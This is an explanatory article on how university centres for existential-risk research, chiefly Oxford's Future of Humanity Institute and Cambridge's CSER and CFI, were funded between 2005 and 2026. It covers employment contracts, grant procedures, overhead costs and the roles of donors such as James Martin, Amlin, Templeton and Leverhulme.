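# How existential-risk research has been paid for: university posts, research-council grants, foundations and effective-altruist donors, 2005 to 2026

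## How universities pay for posts and research

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Global catastrophic risk is a wider term for any risk of very severe harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe, but probably not an existential one.

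Since 2005 a few university centres have made these risks their subject. Four of them, at Oxford and Cambridge, left the fullest records of their money and staff:

- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) worked at the University of Oxford from 2005 to 2024 on humanity's long-term prospects.
- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, dates from 2012.
- The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), based at Cambridge with funding from 2015, studies the consequences of artificial intelligence.
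- The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), at Oxford from 2018 to 2025, set philosophers and economists to work on how to do the most good with limited resources.

All four operated inside universities that have their own rules about who gets a permanent job and what a grant must cover. Depending on those rules, a gift of £1 million can pay for quite different things.

### Permanent and fixed-term posts

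A permanent post is an academic job with no end date, which the university pays for from its own budget or from an endowment (invested money whose yearly return covers the salary). A fixed-term post ends on a set date, usually when its grant runs out. Staff who teach are much more likely to hold permanent posts. Sahin (2026), in *UK academia risks becoming a two-tier workforce*, analysed national staff statistics for 2024-25 and found that 64 per cent of research-only staff were on fixed-term contracts, while 94 per cent of staff who both teach and research, and 96 per cent of professors, had open-ended ones. A centre that only does research therefore hires into a category of staff whose jobs mostly end when a grant does.

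In the United States, a permanent academic post is one with tenure. The American Association of University Professors, in its guide *Tenure*, defines this as an indefinite appointment that the university can end only for cause or in extraordinary circumstances, such as a financial emergency or the closing of a programme. A tenure line is a post that carries tenure or leads to it after a review. Most American academics hold no such post. Colby (2025), in *Tenure and Contingency in US Higher Education, Fall 2023*, put full-time tenured staff at about 23 per cent of faculty outside medicine, down from 39 per cent in 1987. Including staff on the way to tenure, the figure was 32 per cent. Even at the most research-intensive universities, about half of the faculty held jobs that could not lead to tenure, so a centre is not unusual just because most of its staff lack tenure.

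Britain had something close to tenure until the late 1980s. *Memories of jobs for life* (Court, 1997), a retrospective by a researcher at the lecturers' union, described the widespread practice of appointing academics until retirement and dismissing them only for "good cause", such as serious misconduct or incapacity. This protection did not cover every case. In 1988 Hull University gave notice of redundancy to Edgar Page, a lecturer since 1966, under the terms of his appointment, and his appeals failed.

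The *Education Reform Act 1988* set up commissioners to rewrite the statutes of publicly funded universities so that each could dismiss academic staff for redundancy. The change applied to staff appointed or promoted on or after 20 November 1987. The Act defines redundancy broadly, to include dismissal because the university has stopped, or intends to stop, the activity for which it employed the person. The reason for a dismissal must still be sufficient in the circumstances, and the commissioners had to consider academics' freedom to voice unpopular opinions.

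Open-ended contracts replaced tenure in British universities, where people still call them permanent. Most chartered universities adopted a model employment statute with procedures for redundancy, discipline and grievances, according to the University and College Union's page *University statutes* (2007). Staff on open-ended contracts have no end date and have a right to a proper procedure, but closing a research centre can give a university grounds for making its staff redundant.

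Fixed-term staff have some protection too. Under the *Fixed-term Employees (Prevention of Less Favourable Treatment) Regulations 2002*, a person who has worked on fixed-term contracts for four years without a break, and then receives another, becomes a permanent employee unless the employer can objectively justify the fixed term. The University of Cambridge's *Appointments and probation* gives limited external funding as an example of such a justification, but this is an employer's interpretation, not a court's. The CIPD, the professional body for personnel managers, advises employers that the end of a fixed-term contract also counts in law as a dismissal, though redundancy will often be a fair reason for it.

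A researcher on an open-ended contract can still lose the job when a grant stops, if that grant pays the whole salary. Such a job does not count as a permanent post in the sense defined above, because the university has never taken on the cost.

### What a title leaves open

The title "professor" is poor evidence of a permanent post. Oxford's main academic grade is associate professor, which the university's *Academic posts at Oxford* describes as an appointment of up to five years, followed by a review for reappointment until retirement. Especially distinguished associate professors may receive the title of full professor, which does not change their post or duties. Some people in senior research posts also have the title of professor, and Oxford occasionally creates fixed-term professorships.

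The University of Cambridge separates established posts, which are formal university offices, from unestablished ones. At the entry grade, it calls the holder of an established post a "University Assistant Professor" and the holder of an unestablished post an "Assistant Professor". Even the longer title doesn't prove that a post is permanent, since some university offices are fixed-term. In American usage "assistant professor" usually suggests a tenure line, but a 2026 advertisement for an *Assistant Professor (Fixed Term)* in Cambridge's anthropology department offered fifteen months. Identifying the kind of post someone holds therefore requires the end date, if there is one, and the name of whoever pays the salary.

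### How a research council awards a grant

Research councils are public bodies that award research grants after peer review. Seven of Britain's councils are part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), including the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), which covers philosophy.

1. The council opens a call. Some of its schemes take proposals at any time on any subject within its disciplines. Others have a deadline and a theme that the council has chosen.
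2. A researcher applies through a university or other eligible host. The AHRC, in its funding guide, requires the project's leader to have a contract or formal arrangement with the host that lasts at least as long as the grant.
3. Two or more expert reviewers score the proposal from 1 to 6. Two scores of 3 or below end the matter, according to the guide for reviewers from AHRC (2026). Applicants who survive may answer the reviewers' comments.
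4. A panel ranks the surviving bids. In most schemes its members work only from the reviews and the applicant's answer, and AHRC (2025), in its guide for panels, tells them not to review the proposal afresh.
5. The council's directors decide how far down the list the money will stretch. The host then holds the grant and employs the staff.

The rule about contracts favours researchers with permanent posts. Someone with eighteen months left on a contract cannot lead a three-year project unless the host institution promises to extend the contract, and the institution may be slow to do so if it has no money of its own for that person.

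The European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual researchers on behalf of the European Union, sorts applicants by discipline even more plainly. For its 2026 Advanced Grants, ERC (2026) lists 28 panels: nine in the life sciences, eight in the social sciences and humanities, and eleven in the physical sciences and engineering. Applicants choose their panel, and *START SUBMISSION Advanced Call 2026*, the Hebrew University's advice to its own staff, calls the choice "extremely important". Excellence is the only criterion, but according to Horizonte Europa (2026), a Spanish guide to European research funding, panel members first judge a short outline and the applicant's record by themselves, and outside specialists join only at the second and final step. The host institution must also sign a binding letter of support, according to the ERC.

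Research on existential risk fits these arrangements badly. A proposal might ask whether an engineered pandemic could end civilisation, and what governments owe to future generations in preventing it. That work needs virology, political science and moral philosophy, and no panel covers all three. AHRC expects that each reviewer of such a bid may know only one part of it, and asks them to comment on that part alone. Someone still has to assess the proposal as a whole, but the panel is not allowed to re-review it.

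A proposal fails if two reviewers score it low, so modest doubts can make rejection much more likely. Suppose three reviewers score independently, and each has a one-in-five chance of marking a sound proposal low. It then fails about 10 per cent of the time. If unfamiliarity raises each reviewer's chance of a low mark to one in three, it fails 26 per cent of the time. These probabilities are assumed, and the disadvantage to unfamiliar work is inferred from the procedure rather than from measured success rates. The councils try to offset it. They have agreed to share the review of bids that cross their boundaries, and AHRC urges its reviewers not to shy away from speculative work.

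### Full economic cost and the 80 per cent rule

Employing a researcher costs a university more than the salary. In the University of Dundee's formula, the full economic cost of a project is the sum of three parts. Directly incurred costs are what the project spends, such as the researcher's pay and travel. Directly allocated costs are its share of resources the university already has, chiefly buildings and senior academics' time. Indirect costs are its share of central services such as the library and the finance office. Universities usually charge for buildings and central services at a set yearly rate for each full-time person, according to the University of Reading's *Introduction to full economic costing*.

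UK research councils ask for the full cost of a project and, under UKRI's general rule, usually pay 80 per cent of it, leaving the host institution to pay the rest. Some private funders pay only direct costs. The Healthcare Infection Society, for instance, covers salaries, travel and equipment but leaves the host to pay for buildings and administration.

A three-year postdoctoral post shows the difference. The University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in Metamorphic Geochemistry*, an advertisement for a 36-month job starting in July 2026, offers between £39,424 and £43,984 a year. This example uses a salary of £42,000, which is within that range. The other figures are assumptions: an extra 25 per cent of salary for the employer's pension and national insurance payments, £2,500 a year for travel, £5,000 for a supervisor's time, £8,000 for buildings, £32,000 for central services,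 and no pay rises.

| Three-year cost | Full cost | Council grant at 80% | Gift for direct costs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, pension, national insurance | £157,500 | £126,000 | £157,500 |
| Travel | £7,500 | £6,000 | £7,500 |
| Supervisor's time | £15,000 | £12,000 | £0 |
| Buildings | £24,000 | £19,200 | £0 |
| Central services | £96,000 | £76,800 | £0 |
| Total | £300,000 | £240,000 | £165,000 |
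| Left to the university | n/a | £60,000 | £135,000 |

On these assumptions, the gift leaves the university with more than twice the shortfall that the council grant does, even though the gift covers all of the researcher's pay. If central services cost £50,000 a year instead, the shortfalls grow to about £71,000 for the grant and £189,000 for the gift. Not all of that is new spending, since the library would be open anyway, but the university still has to cover it from other income. A host faculty (the department that employs a centre's staff and must approve its hiring and fundraising) may therefore have reason to be wary of a large donation. A donor who agrees to pay overheads in full removes the problem and leaves the host better off than a council grant would.

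The rule also means that anyone adding up announced awards has to know whether each figure is the full cost or the amount the funder pays. EPSRC's *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, a 2026 call from the UK council for engineering and the physical sciences, offers a first research grant with a full cost of up to £7.5 million, of which the council pays £6 million. The larger grant to follow has a full cost of £40 million, of which the council pays £32 million. The council pays for some items in full, such as this call's separate grant for training doctoral students.

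### Six classes of funder

Money for these centres came from six kinds of source: universities, research councils, effective-altruist donors, independent foundations, industry and other private donors. Universities can pay out of fees, general public funding or endowment. The research councils include the ERC as well as the British bodies. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and effective-altruist donors are funders that belong to it or work closely with it, above all Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Independent foundations are charitable grant-makers outside that movement, such as the Leverhulme Trust and the Templeton foundations. The other private donors are individuals and family trusts.

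Two funders are hard to classify. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a co-founder of CSER, gives his own money and decides where it goes, but he has long worked alongside the effective-altruist movement and supports many of the same organisations. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit he also helped to found, has passed on money from donors such as Elon Musk who are not effective altruists in any ordinary sense. Both count as effective-altruist donors here because the test is whether a funder works closely with the movement, not whether it is a member. Under a stricter test, they would count as other private donors.

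Counting Tallinn or the Institute as an effective-altruist donor can change a centre's effective-altruist share. A hypothetical centre with an income of £1 million receives £250,000 from Open Philanthropy, £200,000 from Tallinn, and the rest from councils and foundations. Its effective-altruist share is 45 per cent if Tallinn is counted and 25 per cent if he is not. Where he or the Institute gave a large part of a centre's money, it is useful to have both totals.

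### Three measures of dependence

The share of a centre's income that comes from one class of funder is the obvious measure of its dependence on them, but it is easy to get wrong because lists of grants leave out what the university contributes. In the example above, a list would show only the £165,000 gift, and the donor would appear to be the sole funder of a post for which the university was paying 45 per cent of the cost.

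A second measure is the share of a centre's posts that the university pays for itself. A centre may get nearly all its income from one donor and still have a director and two lecturers whom the university pays and who would remain if the donor left. The measure has to count only posts at the centre, because a professor with a permanent job in another department may give the centre some of their time or only lend it their name.

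The last is what happens to staff when a grant ends. The university or another funder may take over the salary, or the contract may lapse. This comes closest to what dependence means in practice, but it can be observed only afterwards and usually in only a few cases. An old staff list doesn't show whether a researcher left for a better job or because the contract ran out, so the grant's end date matters as much as the date the person left.

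## 2005 to 2014: a benefactor, an insurer and academic grants at Oxford

FHI began in 2005 with enough money for three years. Its founder and director was Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had come to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy as a postdoctoral fellow. The money was a small portion of a gift to Oxford that year from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist and philanthropist. He gave more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom heard of Martin's plans through Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher, and made his case to the university's development office. According to institute lore, Bostrom also sat next to Martin at a donors' dinner.

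The gift reached FHI through the new James Martin 21st Century School (now the Oxford Martin School), which housed several research institutes. FHI's job there was to look out for long-term issues that cut across the other institutes' subjects. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, argues in his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and that FHI started with none of these. He also credits Martin with speaking up for the institute on his visits to Oxford. Sandberg warns that his account is not unbiased, but it is the fullest record of FHI's early funding.

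Martin counts here as an "other private donor", although a university body handed out his money. He made the gift before effective altruism existed as a movement. The Oxford Martin School extended its support several times. Its direct funding ended in 2012, according to the School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*.

### What the income adds up to

In a long footnote, Sandberg sets out what FHI received from its main sources up to 2016.

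| Source | Years | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1,300,000 | 30% |
| Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1,200,000 | 27% |
| A private donor, supplementing that programme | 2012–2014 | £225,000 | 5% |
| Amlin, an insurer | 2013–2016 | £900,000 | 21% |
| Other individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 | 17% |
| Total | | £4,385,000 | 100% |

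The Martin School provided 57 per cent of this money, Amlin 21 per cent and private donors 22 per cent. Sandberg gives the split as 60, 20 and 20 per cent. The difference could be due to rounding, or the £760,000 from individuals may already include the £225,000 donation. In that case, the total falls to £4.16 million and the shares become 60, 22 and 18 per cent.

A larger problem is that the split leaves out project grants. Sandberg's own history describes an EU-funded project that began in 2006, but the footnote includes none of its money. The footnote also omits the grants that FHI's researchers won from the Future of Life Institute in 2015 and the ERC grant that followed. A reader relying on the split would wrongly conclude that public research money played no part in FHI's first decade.

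The effect depends on the size of the missing grants. If we assume they came to £500,000, the Martin School's share would drop to 51 per cent and project grants would make up 10 per cent. At £1 million, the School's share would be 46 per cent and that of project grants 19 per cent, close to the shares from Amlin and the private donors. The School would remain the largest single source in both cases, but in the second it would supply less than half of the income.

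The footnote is more useful for estimating the most that effective altruists could have given. Individual donors gave only 22 per cent of the listed income, and it is unlikely that all of them belonged to the movement. Including the missing public grants would lower that share. In these years FHI depended on a benefactor from outside the movement, and then on an insurer as well.

The first Martin grant and its extensions averaged about £186,000 a year from 2006 to 2012. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) reports that by 2014 a researcher cost FHI around £55,000 a year in salary, pension, national insurance and rent, and a professor much more. Three researchers would have used £165,000, leaving about £21,000 for a director. Salaries were lower in 2006, but the institute had little room to hire anyone else without another grant.

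### ENHANCE and the chase for grants

FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008 to study human enhancement, the use of technology to raise people's abilities above the normal range. FHI shared the Oxford part of the project with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which was in the same building. Together they studied the ethics and social effects of improving human cognition. Such improvements, for example through a drug that sharpens memory, raise questions about fairness and safety but do not obviously threaten humanity's survival.

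Sandberg says FHI staff handled the mismatch by producing the "deliverables" that the project required while trying to protect space for the questions they cared about more. The institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, so a report for a funder took a noticeable share of its time.

Money also affected whom FHI could hire. Faculty members from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, and candidates had to show that they could produce work that other academics would recognise. According to Ough, Sandberg explained some neuroscience to the faculty assessors at his interview, mentioned that he could design websites, and got the job. Successful candidates took temporary contracts with no teaching duties.

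In about 2011, Bostrom wrote on the internet forum LessWrong that FHI's work was dispersed because it lacked unrestricted money and future guarantees, and so "we have to chase academic funding pots". Sandberg's history quotes the comment in its ninth footnote. Bostrom was answering the charge that FHI spent too much effort on side topics, and he worried that private donors might hold those topics against it. As a director appealing for unrestricted gifts, he had a reason to blame restricted ones, so the comment is better evidence of what FHI wanted than of how much work it lost. Sandberg does support him, though, recalling that staff might have to research less relevant topics "just to pay the bills".

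The European grant probably made enhancement a larger part of FHI's early programme, but FHI would have studied it anyway. Bostrom and Sandberg had both belonged to the Extropians, an online group of transhumanists, who hope to improve human biology and lifespans radically. Savulescu, who had led Bostrom to Martin's money, shared the interest in enhancement. ENHANCE finished in 2008, but FHI began to wind down its research on cognitive enhancement only around 2010, after its members concluded that other subjects, such as global catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence, were likely to matter more.

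### What FHI produced on this money

FHI kept publishing while it sought grants. By its own count, it produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007, with another 32 papers in preparation. Those totals cover every subject, and Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of the work might have been done to satisfy grants.

In 2008 Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection on threats such as asteroid impacts, nuclear war and advanced nanotechnology. FHI held a conference on the same subject that year, which Sandberg regards as a milestone in building an academic community around these risks. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg published a paper on how to treat an expert calculation that a disaster is extremely unlikely. If physicists put the chance that a particle accelerator will destroy the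 planet at one in a billion, the chance that their theory, model or arithmetic contains a mistake may be far higher, which makes the calculation much less reassuring than it appears.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) listed its key papers by subject on the page that announced its closure. Of the thirteen on existential and catastrophic risk that date from the institute's lifetime, seven appeared by 2013. FHI had far fewer staff in those years than at its later peak of about 40. The comparison is imperfect because the institute chose the list itself and older papers have had longer to become known, but it is evidence against the idea that restricted money kept FHI from its central subject. The restrictions probably slowed its progress and prevented it from hiring some people.

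Bostrom's best-known work supports the case for flexible funding. He began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on artificial intelligence kept growing until it became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of machines much cleverer than people. In 2011 he secured the Martin School's second round of funding, for a programme on the impacts of future technology. The programme's mission was broad enough to cover both that book and work that has little to do with human extinction, such as Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's widely cited estimate that 47 per cent of jobs may be at risk from automation.

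### Amlin and the danger of shared models

Amlin, a reinsurance company, brought FHI a problem from its own business. Reinsurers sell insurance to other insurers, so they need to estimate how much a bad hurricane or earthquake might cost. They do this with complex mathematical models, and many companies use the same few.

Amlin asked whether shared models might create a systemic risk like the one behind the financial crisis of 2007–8, where failure spreads through the whole market. A company whose own model is wrong may lose a great deal of money, but if most of the industry relies on a model with the same error, most firms will hold too little money against the same disaster and many could fail at once.

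FHI's researchers studied the biases of people who use such models, how beliefs spread through the insurance industry, and the market itself. The collaboration produced a scoring system for systemic risk in 2015, and the Oxford Martin School lists a report on it, *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, among FHI's publications. FHI later handed the research to a collaboration with another Oxford group, the Institute for New Economic Thinking.

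Sandberg calls the work useful and indirectly linked to FHI's interests, but "not a natural fit". The 2010 paper on mistaken risk calculations and the Amlin project were both about what happens when people trust a model too much. But the stakes were very different, because a wave of insurer insolvencies would be a serious economic event, but not one that anybody at FHI had set out to prevent. According to Ough, the institute had to do the insurance research in return for the money, and Sandberg managed to find it "ravishingly interesting".

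FHI also had earlier connections with the insurance industry. Peter Taylor, a research associate, had started the Lighthill Risk Network to bring scientific expertise to insurers. Sandberg had held a fellowship from AXA, another insurer, to work on robust risk estimation, according to the World Economic Forum's *Anders Sandberg*. That subject was much closer to FHI's own agenda, so whether industry money pulled the institute away from that agenda depended more on the terms of each award than on its source.

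### Whose salaries the money paid in 2014

By April 2014 FHI was much larger but no more financially secure. Nick Beckstead, then a research fellow at FHI, interviewed its manager, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, about its need for money. Beckstead warned readers that he might be biased, but their figures agree with Sandberg's on the main point.

The institute had a yearly budget of about £700,000 and directly employed twelve people, nine of them researchers. More than 80 per cent of the money came from "industry and academic funders" through two large projects. These were evidently the Amlin collaboration and the Martin School's technology programme, not research-council grants. Spread evenly over the years Sandberg gives, the two awards come to about £625,000 a year, or 89 per cent of the budget.

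One project had sixteen months left, until August 2015, and the other was due to end in April 2016. FHI had no guaranteed grant income after that. The first project paid for the institute's conferences, visitors and website, as well as the salary of Bostrom, a professor who had directed the institute for nine years. Ó hÉigeartaigh had not yet found replacement funding.

Other researchers drew on a patchwork of awards, some of them tied to a single person:

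- Daniel Dewey, who worked on the safety of artificial intelligence, had a fellowship that Alexander Tamas, a philanthropist, was paying for until summer 2015.
- Toby Ord was about to move onto a new Leverhulme grant for population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may or may not come to exist.
- Sandberg hoped that a small AHRC grant, then in its final round of assessment, would cover part of his salary.

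Personal awards made a centre's accounts harder to interpret, because they could support a researcher without adding to the centre's general funds. They could also give that researcher more freedom. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought Bostrom and Dewey could work almost entirely on what they believed most important, while the others faced fairly substantial constraints from their funders.

FHI held about £100,000 in reserves and general-purpose funds, and had recently used some of its reserves to pay two researchers between grants. About eighteen months earlier, it had advertised one position and found four applicants it would have liked to hire, but it could afford only one. It hired another a year later, and a different project took on a third.

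A post at FHI cost donors considerably less than it cost research councils, because the institute could usually persuade Oxford to waive full economic costing on posts funded by philanthropists. With the waiver, a gift of £77,000 covered a researcher for a year, along with travel, conferences and some administrative help. This gave FHI a practical reason to look for private gifts, besides the freedom they brought.

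*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* estimates that, over its whole life, FHI offered to extend the first contracts of perhaps 30 per cent of the people it hired. The report presents this low rate as the result of a deliberate willingness to take chances on people who might not work out. In 2014, though, Ó hÉigeartaigh was asking for money to extend the contracts of strong researchers whose funding would soon run out.

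## 2012 to 2022: Templeton and Leverhulme grants

While FHI was looking for money to keep its researchers, its manager was helping to start CSER in Cambridge. CSER's founders were Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a retired professor of cosmology; Huw Price, Cambridge's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy; and Jaan Tallinn. They announced the centre in November 2012, before they had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a 2013 progress report. Its first postdoctoral researchers started almost three years later, in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*.

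### Three years of seed money

A gift from Tallinn covered the first part of that gap. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* says his donation set up the centre, but gives no sum. The money paid for lectures, workshops, publicity and staff time for writing grant applications. It also paid FHI for part of the time of the acting manager, evidently Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who held the same job at FHI. FHI used that payment to hire part-time help. An existing Cambridge institute, the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), agreed to host CSER and handle its logistics.

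Tallinn was therefore paying mostly for CSER to look for research money, work that few grants cover. The founders hoped to hire a full team in spring 2014 with a large European grant, but the bid failed in the final round. CSER reported the failure in an announcement that also named two new donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, whose gifts would support another year of events, networking and fundraising. Wage worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, an effective-altruist careers advice organisation, so he counts as an effective-altruist donor. Elenowitz, who counts as another private donor, was managing director of Golden Seeds, a New York fund that invests in young companies, and had previously worked with Cambridge's fundraising office. The announcement gives no sums for their gifts either.

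### The first Templeton grant

The money for researchers came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, one of three grant-makers that the investor John Templeton founded. Its grant *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, which Price directed, provided $2,744,668 from October 2015 to September 2018, an average of about $915,000 a year.

The "extreme" risks in the project's title came from new technologies, such as artificial intelligence and biotechnology, that might give a few people the power to do catastrophic harm or remove that power from human control altogether. CSER promised a method for studying these risks more than any particular finding. It would start with a preliminary model of what studying and managing them required, put parts of the model into practice, and revise it based on what worked. It also promised scientific papers, best practices for reducing the risks, and a larger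 community of scholars, technologists and policymakers who knew about them.

CSER grew from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016. CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) lists seven recruits besides Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh:

- Shahar Avin was classifying the ways in which a global catastrophe might happen.
- Yang Liu worked on decision theory for advanced AI.
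- Bonnie Wintle worked on horizon-scanning, which means looking systematically for early signs of new threats.
- Catherine Rhodes combined research on biological risk with managing projects.
- Julius Weitzdörfer studied the law of disasters.
- Simon Beard studied population ethics and alternatives to cost-benefit analysis.
- Adrian Currie studied how the culture of science affects research on extreme risks.

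The update does not match these people to grants. The foundation's list of the project's papers includes a horizon scan of biological engineering, and work on whether people who are still deciding what to do can also predict what they will do. Those were Wintle's and Liu's subjects, so the grant probably paid for some of their research, although a paper that credits a grant doesn't prove that the grant paid its author's salary. Another paper on the list argues that narratives are central to reconstructing history, a subject far from human extinction. FHI had done research at some distance from its main subject to satisfy European and insurance funders, but this grant for extreme risks seems to have left the project's philosophers free to work on other philosophical questions.

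CSER couldn't use most of its grants to employ people for communications, fundraising or administration, and Ó hÉigeartaigh described the centre as heavily constrained in these areas. He wanted unrestricted money so that CSER could hold a workshop at short notice, support a promising PhD student, or add something to a grant application to improve its chances.

He also warned that, without new money, all of CSER's funding would end in September 2018. The Templeton grant ended that month, and the foundation's next grant did not begin until December 2019. The centre did not shrink in the fourteen months between the grants. By its own figures, it spent £789,000 in 2017–18 and £801,000 in 2018–19.

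At least three of the seven recruits also stayed after the grant ended. In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes announced funding for 2019 to 2024 and Rhodes's promotion to executive director. CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* (2020) mentions recent work by Avin and Beard. The reports don't explain departures, so it is unclear how many of the other four left because their contracts ran out.

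### A smaller grant for "global risk"

The Templeton World Charity Foundation provided $1,606,435 from December 2019 to November 2022 for *A Science of Global Risk*, with Rees as director. The foundation describes the previous project as a "pilot", although it cost 71 per cent more than this one.

The subject had widened by then. The first project was meant to reduce the risk of "our species being wiped out by its own technological success". The second dealt with risks whose effects no single region or industry can contain, such as pandemics, biodiversity loss and the malicious use of AI. Most of these are closer to global catastrophic risks than to existential risks. The change may have come from the foundation, from Rees or from CSER's newer staff. Ó hÉigeartaigh had predicted in 2016 that the centre would move towards grants for hiring scientists as it built up expertise, so the change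 was at least partly CSER's own plan.

The project had three strands: forecasting global risks and modelling how they interact, designing policies to manage them, and building a community of people who would use the research. Its promised outputs were academic papers, policy reports, two books and material for the general public. CSER recruited three people for it in early 2020. Lara Mani, a geoscientist who had developed video games to teach people in the Eastern Caribbean about volcanoes, took a postdoctoral post in communication and outreach. Clarissa Rios Rojas took another in public policy. Catherine Richards, who was finishing a PhD in engineering, became Rees's part-time research assistant.

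None of the three was recruited as a forecaster, so the forecasting strand presumably relied on people CSER already employed. It is unclear whether another funder took over the three posts after November 2022. The centre's overall funding was more secure than in 2018, because it was also recruiting up to four researchers on a different grant that ran until August 2024.

The foundation files both awards under "Other Charitable Purposes", which looks like a category for grants outside its main themes. If so, existential risk was not an established part of its programme. The evidence here suggests that only one of the three Templeton charities supported CSER. The other two, the John Templeton Foundation and the Templeton Religion Trust, make their own grants, and neither is among the ten funders that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes thanked by name for 2019 to 2024, though they also thanked unnamed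 benefactors.

### Leverhulme's ten years for AI

The Leverhulme Trust made a larger and much longer commitment in December 2015, awarding Cambridge £10 million over ten years to set up CFI. Ó hÉigeartaigh developed the proposal at CSER with CRASSH's help, but CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) describes CFI as a separate centre.

Price became its director, with Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor of information engineering, as his deputy. Branches, or "spokes", at three other universities were led by Nick Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) reports that Bostrom expected the money to let FHI "significantly further scale up" its research, but does not give Oxford's share.

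Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, expected the grant to fund about ten new postdoctoral posts across the four universities. He hoped that ten years of funding would help the field offer talented people "lasting careers", and said the centre would also try to raise longer-term funding. The award created no permanent posts. It was due to end in the mid-2020s, and by then Cambridge was tying new posts to a master's degree.

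Ó hÉigeartaigh gave different audiences different impressions of how much of CFI's research would concern existential risk. He told readers of the Future of Life Institute's website, many of whom worried about AI and extinction, that CFI would have long-term safety "at its core". The university's press release quotes him as saying that CFI would place CSER's concerns about high-level AI "in a broader context". The two statements are compatible, as he also told the website's readers that CFI's remit would be wider than CSER's, including autonomous weapons and the philosophical and practical questions that would arise if machines became more intelligent than people later this century. In 2016 CSER described CFI's first five Cambridge posts as covering technical AI safety, AI roadmapping (working out which advances might come when), policy and responsible innovation, and philosophy. Only the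 first of those subjects is plainly about preventing disasters, though the others could contribute.

No published budget divides the £10 million by subject, so whether Leverhulme or Templeton gave more to existential-risk research depends on the share assumed. If half of Leverhulme's money went to existential risk, that came to £5 million over ten years, compared with the roughly £3 million that CSER received from the two Templeton grants together. If only a quarter did, the total was £2.5 million and Templeton gave more. Even at half, Leverhulme's £500,000 a year was less than the first Templeton grant, which was worth about £610,000 a year at the exchange rate of December 2015.

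### Population ethics at Oxford

Leverhulme also paid for the population-ethics project that Toby Ord was about to join in 2014. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy lists the Trust as the sponsor and Professor Hilary Greaves, a member of the faculty, as the director. The faculty's description does not mention FHI and gives no amount or dates. The grant is part of FHI's history because it was a source of Ord's salary, but it cannot be counted as a known sum in FHI's income.

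The project's subject bears directly on how bad extinction would be. The harm falls mainly on those who die if people who never come to exist lose nothing by it, but the loss could be far greater if the good lives they would have had also count, because there might have been a very large number of them. The faculty's description of the project instead starts from climate policy, healthcare and the belief that the world is overpopulated. A reviewer in moral philosophy could recognise these topics as important without any interest in existential risk. The Trust could therefore fund work that FHI wanted, through Greaves's project, without accepting FHI's priorities.

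### Did the foundations back professors or a field?

The foundations may have made these grants because they trusted eminent professors and would have supported them on almost any subject. Price held a named chair, Ghahramani and Greaves were professors, and Rees was among Britain's best-known scientists and had won the Templeton Prize in 2011. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that CSER's first successful grants leaned towards philosophy and social science partly because of its leadership and "initial reputational resources".

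But established academics lead most large grants, so their names on these ones prove little. The failed European bid is a better test. Price, Rees, Bostrom and the economist Partha Dasgupta led it, and CSER's advisory board included Stephen Hawking. Those reputations may have helped the bid reach the final round, but they weren't enough for it to win.

The explanation fits Leverhulme fairly well. CFI was one of four centres to win a competition for "bold, disruptive thinking", according to Trinity College Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*, and the call did not ask for work on AI. Gordon Marshall, the Trust's director, described the awards as a vote of confidence in outstanding researchers. But he included researchers "at every level", and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who developed the winning proposal, was not a professor. The Trust was at least willing to let good researchers choose an unfamiliar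 subject.

A later grant also suggests that the Leverhulme Trust was more interested in backing good philosophers, whatever they concluded, than in building up the field. From spring 2024 it funded Richard Pettigrew, a professor at the University of Bristol, to challenge longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most morally. His example is a choice between preventing 1,000 deaths for certain and reducing the chance of human extinction this century by one in a billion. With about eight billion people alive, the second option saves only eight of them on average, so the argument for it has to count future generations. Pettigrew asks whether people's attitudes to risk should change the answer.

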